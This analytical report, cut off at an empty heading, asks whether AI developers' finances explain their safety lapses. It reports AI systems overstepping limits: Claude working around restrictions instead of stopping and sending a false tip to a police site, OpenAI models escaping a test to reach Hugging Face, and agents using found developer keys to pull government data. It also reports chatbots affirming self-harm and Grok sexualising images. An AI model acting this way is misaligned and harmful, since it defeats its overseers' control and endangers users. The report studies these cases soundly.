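Safety grades combine many judgements, so they may not show a difference in one kind of conduct. Comparing similar lapses, such as missing system cards at Google and OpenAI, avoids this problem. The richer developers did not do consistently better on late system cards, sexual content involving minors or harm to distressed users. xAI usually did worst, but Google and Meta each had at least one lapse that a shortage of money can't explain.

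### System cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, although it called the model its most capable yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three sets of promises that this appeared to break, which Google had made at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

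Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune. A longer report followed in late June. Google said that the March version was only a preview and that the full report would come with the final version. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter that August in which sixty lawmakers rejected this explanation. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google answered that it was keeping its promises and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

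OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card and, unlike Google, did not promise one. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many tests. When the company later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported some safety scores for it. The model resisted 96% of human-written *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), but scored only 0.23 on a harder academic test. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late.

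xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card and did not answer questions about whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. xAI published a card in August, about six weeks after the release. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had called the omission "reckless". He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but told readers on X that they at least tested their models and documented the findings (Futurism quotes the post). Marks works for a competitor, though his complaint about the missing card was accurate.

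Google did better than xAI, since it answered questions and published a card sooner. It is harder to say whether it did better than OpenAI. Google eventually published a full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI never published one on GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 was less capable than other OpenAI models that had cards, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's best model and clearly the kind its promises covered. Meta, the other parent-backed developer, published a card for Llama 4 that critics found about as thin as Google's. Anthropic, which was steadily losing money at the time, has usually published its cards on the day of release.

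Alphabet could easily have paid for a model card, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the delay at Google. Two outsiders, guessing at motives, pointed to competition. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, blamed a "competitive rush to dominate the field". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that companies felt more pressure than before to be first.

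### Model releases in 2026

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report by the time they release each new or substantially modified model, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Disputes since then have mostly been about whether a developer followed its framework, not whether it published a report.

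OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February and published a system card with it. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had not put in place extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, said OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for a model with that rating.

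OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company admitted its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and on the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, which its leaders can overrule. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want the leaders to give up that power. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation, so the breach remains an allegation.

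A week after OpenAI's release, Google faced a similar complaint. On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a well-known reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Asked about this, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier tests still applied. It later said that it had done more tests and that these confirmed the model was safe.

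Seven days later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, concludes that Deep Think had probably been running on this model all along. If so, the public had used it for a week while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Gallagher inferred this from the timing and the jump in scores, in an article that sets out the Midas Project's case against the companies.

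xAI's clearest breach came earlier, in August 2025. Its new framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the company's own documents showed the violation. Unlike the disputes about OpenAI and Google, this one concerns a number that xAI had chosen and then exceeded. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found nothing in xAI's procedures to connect a breached threshold with a decision about release.

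Meta's record improved during 2026. It launched Muse Spark on 8 April (Kahn, 2026) and announced a safety report the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The full report is dated 28 April (Meta, 2026), so Meta either finished it 20 days late or revised an earlier version. Meta's evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) is dated 9 July, the day the model came out according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). In that report, Meta disclosed that the model reached the "high risk" threshold in some areas before the company added safeguards.

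Anthropic had not broken the rules it published, but critics faulted it for publishing a separate and much thinner framework to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The law therefore did not cover the company's more detailed voluntary policy, from which it later removed its promise to pause. Gallagher regards the separate framework as a way to minimise the commitments Anthropic could be punished for breaking.

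| Release | Complaint | Developer's answer | Access to money at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Short card, three weeks late | It was a preview, and a full report would follow | Unconstrained |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No card | It was not a frontier model | Unconstrained |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No card for about six weeks | None, though an adviser said xAI had run tests | Doubtful |
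| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Broke xAI's limit on lying | The limit did not apply to coding models | Doubtful |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Lacked safeguards that the framework seemed to require | The framework required them only for more independent models | Unconstrained |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | No new published risk tests | Earlier tests applied, and later ones found it safe | Unconstrained |

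In five of these six cases, the developer argued that its promise did not cover the release, or did not cover it yet. Google used this defence as readily as OpenAI and xAI did. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which gives neither richer nor poorer developers much reason to read their promises more strictly.

### Sexual content and minors

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and staff from its legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said that the passages allowing such conversations were mistakes and contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

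OpenAI had a similar problem that April, when TechCrunch found that ChatGPT would write erotica for accounts registered to teenagers. OpenAI's rules prohibited this, and the company called it a bug and said it was releasing a fix. In September it introduced parental controls, and in October Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had proved their age, starting in December. OpenAI then postponed the launch. Erotica would probably have attracted subscribers, so the delay may have cost OpenAI revenue while it was losing money.

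Meta's lapse looks worse than OpenAI's, despite Meta's wealth. Several departments at Meta had approved a bad rule, whereas a technical fault can cause a chatbot to break a good one. Meta could have corrected the rule by deleting a few passages, so the cost of a fix can't explain why the rule stayed in place until a journalist asked about it. Meta may still have had a commercial motive, since it earns more from advertising when people spend longer on its apps.

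xAI's lapse affected far more people. In late December 2025 an update to Grok let users turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. One estimate put the output at 6,700 images an hour, according to Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

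Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but also gave people a new reason to subscribe. A company in need of revenue might respond this way, and xAI had large debts at the time. But xAI also had ample warning. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, lists Grok's failures on its *xAI* page. They include an earlier case in which Grok's image generator reportedly produced fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift without a user asking for nudity.

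The problem continued after xAI's changes in January. In June 2026 police in Arkansas arrested a photographer accused of using Grok that spring to make sexual abuse images of a 10-year-old client and other children. The client's family sued xAI. A determined offender can sometimes defeat reasonable precautions, so this case alone doesn't prove that xAI was careless. The December images are much stronger evidence of carelessness, because ordinary users could make them by replying to a post.

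OpenAI's lapse of this kind was the least serious and xAI's the most serious, with Meta, the richest of the three, in between. The hypothesis that a shortage of money makes developers less safe would therefore look right if we compared Meta only with xAI, and wrong if we compared it only with OpenAI.

### Harm to distressed users

The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google. The families allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' thoughts of self-harm before the users died by suicide.

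In the best-known suit, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility, and replied in court that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides.

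The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety tests for its GPT-4o model into a single week in May 2024 to launch a day before a Google event. This is the most useful claim for a study of money and safety because it concerns a management decision, not just a bad conversation. If it is true, the immediate cause was a race with a richer rival. A shortage of money could have made the race seem more urgent, but the allegation doesn't show that it did.

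Google faces similar claims. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, sued the company over his son's suicide. He alleges that Gemini drew his son into a delusion that the chatbot was his wife. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot start-up Character.AI also settled lawsuits brought by families, including that of a 14-year-old boy. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, but did not own the company.

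Each company says in its defence that its chatbot repeatedly told the user to get help. A court could accept this and still decide that the chatbot should have ended the conversation or alerted somebody. No verdict has yet established that either company was less careful than the other.

OpenAI has faced more of these suits than Google, which looks like the best support for the hypothesis among the three kinds of lapse, but far more people were confiding in ChatGPT than in Gemini. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If Gemini had handled such conversations equally badly but had a quarter as many of them, we would expect Google to have faced about a quarter as many suits.

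### Why a raw count misleads

A developer's recorded lapses depend on three things:

recorded lapses = number of users × true lapses per user × chance of discovery

For lapses such as late system cards, the relevant rate is per release rather than per user. A developer with two late cards in 20 releases has a better record than one with one late card in three releases.

Suppose Careful has 400 million users and one true lapse for every 10 million of them. Careless has 50 million users and four true lapses for every 10 million. Careful monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds, so 60% of its lapses become known. Careless does little of either, and only 15% of its lapses become known.

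| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 million | 50 million |
| True lapses per 10 million users | 1 | 4 |
| True lapses | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of discovery | 60% | 15% |
| Recorded lapses | 24 | 3 |
| Recorded lapses per 10 million users | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Careful looks eight times as bad as Careless on a raw count of known lapses, but the two look equally safe when the count is divided by the number of users. Careless is in fact four times as dangerous to each user, which someone could work out only by also knowing the chance of discovery. Outsiders can estimate how many users a developer has, but they can rarely measure how many of its lapses stay hidden.

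Small differences at each stage of reporting can produce a large difference in the chance that a harm is discovered. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out six steps between a harm and its entry in a public database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. About 53% of harms reach the database if each step succeeds 90% of the time, but only about 12% do if each succeeds 70% of the time.

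A product's design also affects which safety lapses people notice. Grok often answers in public on X, where a journalist can see a shocking reply within minutes. ChatGPT conversations are private, and a family may discover one only after the user has died. People may therefore be more likely to discover xAI's worst outputs than OpenAI's, even though xAI publishes less about itself.

Money can also affect whether lapses are discovered. Monitoring takes staff and computing power, so a developer that runs short of cash may cut it. The developer could then have more lapses but record fewer, which would make it look safer than before.

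A rich company may have its own reason to keep few records of harm. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that fear of lawsuits deters companies from recording harm, because people who sue can demand to see the records. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, cites a March 2026 jury verdict that held Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction. About 2,000 similar suits were awaiting the outcome. Shavell's reasoning about companies with little to lose implies that those with the most assets have the most to fear from such suits. Lawsuits may therefore discourage record-keeping more at Alphabet and Meta than at a small start-up, though OpenAI and Anthropic now have plenty to lose as well.

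Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, shows how a developer's search for safety lapses can put them on record. The company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

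That July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the public might never have heard of it if Anthropic had not disclosed it. According to Fortune, the police called the two months that Anthropic took to find and report it "unacceptable". Their criticism is fair, because a test that can reach a police website needs closer supervision. But a developer that never checked its logs would have avoided this criticism, because it would not have found the tip.

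OpenAI also disclosed that in July 2026, during a test of its models' hacking ability, the models escaped the limits it had set and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists this as incident 1604. The number of disclosed cases can't show whether Google, Meta and xAI had fewer such escapes, looked less hard for them or published less.

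Monitoring can even produce evidence of a separate lapse. Before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI's software had flagged violent conversations by the user later identified as the suspect. Staff reviewed them and banned the account but did not tell the police, judging that there was no credible and imminent threat. If OpenAI had not noticed the conversations, critics could not ask why it didn't report them. A chatbot company without such software would face a vaguer accusation, although its failure would arguably be greater.

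Companies also differ in how much they publish about misuse. Anthropic reported on misuse of its models in March and August 2025 and publishes the number of accounts it bans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers could measure AI risks, warns that such figures partly reflect how much a company invests in detection. They also include harm the company prevented. A rise in banned accounts may mean that more people are misusing a model, that the developer is catching more of them, or both.

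### Incident counts by developer

The AI Incident Database is the main source for counting AI incidents by company. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Its editors listed 148 more for May to July 2026. Most entries begin with a news story, and many concern harm that a developer could not reasonably have prevented, so an entry is not necessarily a safety lapse by the developer.

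MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts these entries by developer. Among incidents since 2015 involving one of the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI, an independent developer, had the largest share at 14%, followed by Meta, a parent-backed one, at 10%. Incidents involving OpenAI rose sharply in 2023, after it released ChatGPT to the public, which suggests that growth in its user base was a major cause.

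Meta's share covers much more than chatbots. Content moderation software, which decides what social networks remove, was among the systems most often named in incidents before 2023. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that news reports implicate Meta when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram but rarely identify the tool used to make them. The developer is unknown in almost half of all incidents. If journalists name famous companies more readily than obscure ones, famous companies will be overrepresented among the incidents with a known developer.

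*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the American stock market regulator. It links Alphabet to the most incidents of any company in its sample, and OpenAI to the second most. Among private companies, TikTok, Anthropic and X came next, in that order. The study counts companies that used an AI system as well as those that provided it, and Alphabet also owns YouTube and the driverless-car company Waymo. Counting users as well as providers can therefore make a parent-backed developer look worse, because its parent has more businesses in which something can go wrong.

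The same incident can also appear on several companies' records. In one entry, a Russian disinformation network published false stories for chatbots to repeat, and an audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated them in 33% of cases. The database lists all five developers as involved, so adding up the companies' totals would count this incident five times, even though it doesn't show which developers took more care.

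Counting news reports instead of incidents would distort the comparison further. The database listed 44 reports for the school shooting in British Columbia, 34 for Grok's praise of Hitler, and three for the suicide of a Montreal web developer who had talked to ChatGPT. The differences reflect how much attention each event received, and perhaps how easily journalists could find out about it.

A larger collection of incidents does not necessarily make developers easier to compare. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children but did not record who had made or provided each system, so readers cannot use its results to compare Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It also warns that a single product can generate many incidents, and that harm which builds up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, is rarely reported.

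*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes using methods from epidemiology to improve counts of AI incidents. It divides the number of incidents by a measure of how much people use the systems, uses Google search trends to distinguish a real increase in harm from a burst of public interest, and adjusts for delays of days or months between an event and its entry in the database. These corrections would make trends more reliable, but they would not show which developer searches its own records most thoroughly.

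The delay matters most for OpenAI, the only developer likely to have been short of money in late 2026. None of its lapses described above happened after it began having trouble raising funds that September. Raine's parents sued four months after his death, and the allegation about GPT-4o's tests concerned a launch more than a year earlier. If OpenAI had safety lapses in the autumn of 2026, the evidence may not appear in any database until well into 2027.

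## What happened to safety when a developer's finances changed

Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI differ in so many ways that comparing their safety lapses can't show the effect of money. A *within-company comparison*, which follows one company as its finances change, is more informative because founders and culture stay roughly the same. For example, Musk controlled xAI both before and after SpaceX bought it, so a new leader can't explain a change in its safety record.

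All three independent developers gained access to money in the first half of 2026, but none of them got a better overall safety grade. Both richer and poorer developers weakened their promises to pause. OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, once when it had plenty of money and once while it was struggling to raise more.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because other things change along with a company's finances. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, models became more capable, and the reviewers may have become stricter with everybody. *Difference-in-differences* is a method for removing shared changes like these. It takes the change in safety at a company whose finances changed and subtracts the change in safety at a company whose finances stayed about the same.

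The table compares OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) with their scores in the following summer's edition. The two companies make a suitable pair because OpenAI closed its $122 billion funding round between the two editions, while Google DeepMind could rely on Alphabet for funding throughout.

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
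|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (large new funding) | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind (no comparable change) | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Difference | 0.23 | 0.27 | **+0.04** |

OpenAI's safety score fell slightly after the funding, but Google DeepMind's fell by 0.04 points more. The method's estimate of the funding's effect on OpenAI's score is therefore a gain of 0.04 points.

The estimate depends on the assumption of *parallel trends*, which here means that without the new funding OpenAI's score would have changed by the same amount as Google DeepMind's. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the two scores moved together before the funding, and these did not. Between the first edition in 2024 and summer 2025, OpenAI gained 0.78 points and Google DeepMind gained 0.21. Between summer and winter 2025, OpenAI gained 0.21 and Google DeepMind gained 0.32. The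 gap between them therefore changed by 0.57 points in the first interval and 0.11 in the second, both before the $122 billion round. An effect of 0.04 is far too small to distinguish from changes of that size.

Competition between the two companies also complicates the comparison. If OpenAI's new money made Google hurry, Google DeepMind's score might fall, and OpenAI would look better without having improved.

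### Index grades before and after

The next table adds the other developers. The oldest scores come from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the later ones come from the Future of Life Institute.

| Developer | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest change | Access to money between the last two editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Improved: fast-growing revenue, and $65bn raised in May |
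| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Improved: $122bn round |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Probably improved: SpaceX bought it in February |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Ample throughout |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Ample throughout |

The three independent developers' scores fell by 0.187 points on average, while the two parent-backed developers' scores rose by 0.075. The independent developers, which had gained money, therefore did about 0.26 points worse than the parent-backed ones, although the hypothesis predicts they would do better. Most of this difference comes from xAI, and excluding it shrinks the difference to about 0.1 points.

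xAI's grade fell from D to F in the months when it came under a richer owner. Judging by the letter grades, about three quarters of the fall came from two domains, Governance and Accountability (D to F) and Information Sharing (C to D). Both depend heavily on what a company tells the institute. xAI had stopped answering the survey, in which 16 of the 35 questions are about whistleblower protection, and this probably explains much of the fall.

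The grade for testing fell slightly, from D to D-. Reviewers were still judging Grok 4, which xAI had released seven months before SpaceX bought the company, so this grade can't show whether SpaceX's money paid for better tests. SpaceX also raised its $85.7 billion only in June, too late to affect the result.

Some cheap improvements were possible sooner, however. Four months after the purchase, xAI still had its August 2025 safety framework, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Updating a framework and filling in a questionnaire cost almost nothing compared with training a model. If xAI had neglected these things only because it was short of money, it should have been able to do them quickly under SpaceX. The delay suggests that its leaders didn't much want to, although a merger can also distract a company for several months.

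Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ without any improvement in its finances. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies not to answer the winter survey. Meta answered in 2026, and its grade for Information Sharing rose from D- to D+. It also published a longer safety framework in April 2026, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-.

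Meta's grade for Current Harms, however, fell from D+ to D-. The institute had just added major safety incidents and military use to that domain, and one reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Meta's rise therefore reflects better documents, more openness and perhaps somewhat better testing, more than a fall in harm.

Meta's finances can't explain the rise. Meta and Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for July to September, but the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. If tighter cash at either parent company damages safety, or makes its managers more disciplined, the effect could appear in the next edition at the earliest.

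OpenAI's grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from C+ to C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. One passage in the institute's summer report still lists the grade as C+.

In the Risk Assessment domain, OpenAI's and Anthropic's grades both fell from B to C+, while Google DeepMind's stayed at C+ and Meta's rose slightly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's grades fell even though they raised the most money and new money should have helped testing most. Reviewers noted that outside testing of OpenAI's model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

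One possible explanation is that Anthropic's extremely fast sales growth in early 2026 gave it a strong reason to hurry. The metal mines likewise had more injuries when their own metal became more valuable. Another possible explanation is that reviewers expected more tests as the models became more dangerous. That should have lowered Google DeepMind's grade too, but perhaps by less, since it was lower to begin with.

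Anthropic's overall score was almost unchanged, but its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-, even though it gave up its best-known safety promise in the same period. The reviewers liked the new framework's detail and its plans for outside review, but one of them thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that if a model in training became too dangerous for the company's existing security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 was Anthropic's name for protections suited to models that could, for example, help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

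Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the precautions that Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry. Of the stricter ones, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

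- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic would then have to publish its risk assessment but would not have to stop.

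Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change was smaller than it looked. A footnote in the older policy allowed Anthropic to lower its precautions if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent precautions, and Anthropic kept its existing protections. Williams and Freund worried about the loss of the promise to pause, since breaking it would have caused a public outcry, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They thought it was better for the company to be honest about this than to retain a promise it wouldn't follow.

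They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because declaring it could force the company into very costly precautions or a pause. Myers described the same incentive for managers who don't want to invest.

Anthropic's stated reasons were mostly about competition and politics. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It had hoped to use its danger thresholds to persuade governments to act, but this hadn't worked, and its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

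Money was a factor. Anthropic (2026) said it had put the ASL-3 protections in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" but might not be able to do the same with stronger ones. However, its example of a stronger protection was security against the most capable governments, a standard that the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible" and that Anthropic could not meet alone however much money it had.

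A week earlier, Dario Amodei had admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). Commercial pressure may therefore have made the company more worried about falling behind. If Anthropic had dropped the promise mainly because it was short of cash, it might have restored the promise once it was rich. But it revised the policy four more times by 8 July, the last time about six weeks after it raised $65 billion, and the July version still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Six weeks is a short time to reverse a major policy, so this is only weak evidence against a shortage of cash being the main reason.

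OpenAI had made its change much earlier. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's first framework, from December 2023, limited the deployment or development of a model according to its level of risk. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* still requires safeguards during development for models in the most dangerous category, "critical". But it also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to models that others have released. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

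Google DeepMind and Meta did something similar, though neither was short of money. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the promises to pause that it made in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own. Google's April 2026 version allows a release once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Meta's framework allows the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model.

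| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version | Access to money at the time of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Limits on deployment or development according to risk (December 2023) | May adjust safeguards in response to other developers' models (April 2025) | Unconstrained |
| Anthropic | Pause training until protections are ready (May 2025) | Delay only with a clear lead or careful competitors (February 2026) | Doubtful |
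| Google DeepMind | Promises to pause in earlier versions | Release once the appropriate internal body accepts the risk (April 2026) | Unconstrained |
| Meta | Promises to pause in earlier versions | Two executives decide what more a model needs (April 2026) | Unconstrained |

xAI is missing from the table because it had little to weaken. Its framework of August 2025 allows for cases in which the benefits of a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

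Some would judge these changes less harshly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But Anthropic's own documents confirm what it changed, and the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework is clear.

At least three of the four developers weakened their promises when they had good access to money, so a shortage of cash can't be the common cause. Competition is a much better explanation, and it seems to have affected Google as well as Anthropic. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. The reviewers also found that, under all the developers' frameworks, a company need not apply its rules strictly if its competitors don't.

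### OpenAI's two pauses

A company gives up more by pausing work than by making a promise it can easily withdraw, so pauses are a better test of what developers do when they have the money to show restraint.

After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "critical" category for hacking. It announced the pause on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August after setting stricter security rules.

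Fortune (2026) reports that experts estimated OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate the escape. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1% of the $19.2 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. The new safeguards matter more to OpenAI's costs, because it expected them to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, or $200 million for every $1 billion of training affected. OpenAI continued its other research and product work, so the pause didn't stop it from earning money.

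OpenAI had plenty of cash in August and could afford to wait, so its pause fits the hypothesis. But Anthropic also had plenty of cash and didn't pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its most capable models wouldn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic may have been right about its models, which had not attacked another company. Money at most made it easier for OpenAI to pause, and the escape explains the timing.

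The second pause is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In late September OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. On 25 September it also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites that summer. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), some agents had found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. Others had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to.

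By then OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion, and investors were hesitating. It still stopped work on its next product for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to the dates it later gave in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its pause after the Hugging Face escape had lasted 14 days. So OpenAI's willingness to stop hardly changed between the two pauses, even though its access to money got much worse.

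Two pauses are too few to settle the matter, and the incidents that led to them were different. OpenAI could also have had financial reasons for stopping, since investors might have been even less willing to buy shares in a company that seemed unable to control its models.

Stopping may also have cost OpenAI less than it appears, because training and customers compete for the same chips. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, nine days before the second pause began, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If OpenAI could move chips from the paused training to its customers, the added revenue would have offset part of the pause's cost. Nothing OpenAI published shows that it did so.

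Public alarm was also growing. Siddiqui links OpenAI's more cautious mood to resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and news of models escaping their limits. Sam Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause together with competitors. But if the second pause began on 20 September, it started five days before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done on government websites, so the reaction to that disclosure can't have caused it. Condon describes the decision as coming hours after the disclosure, in which case the reaction could have played a part. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

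Lawmakers wanted developers to slow down, while President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But in June his administration's Commerce Department had already ordered Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A developer that expects the government to block a dangerous model has less to lose by delaying it voluntarily.

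### Anthropic's delay

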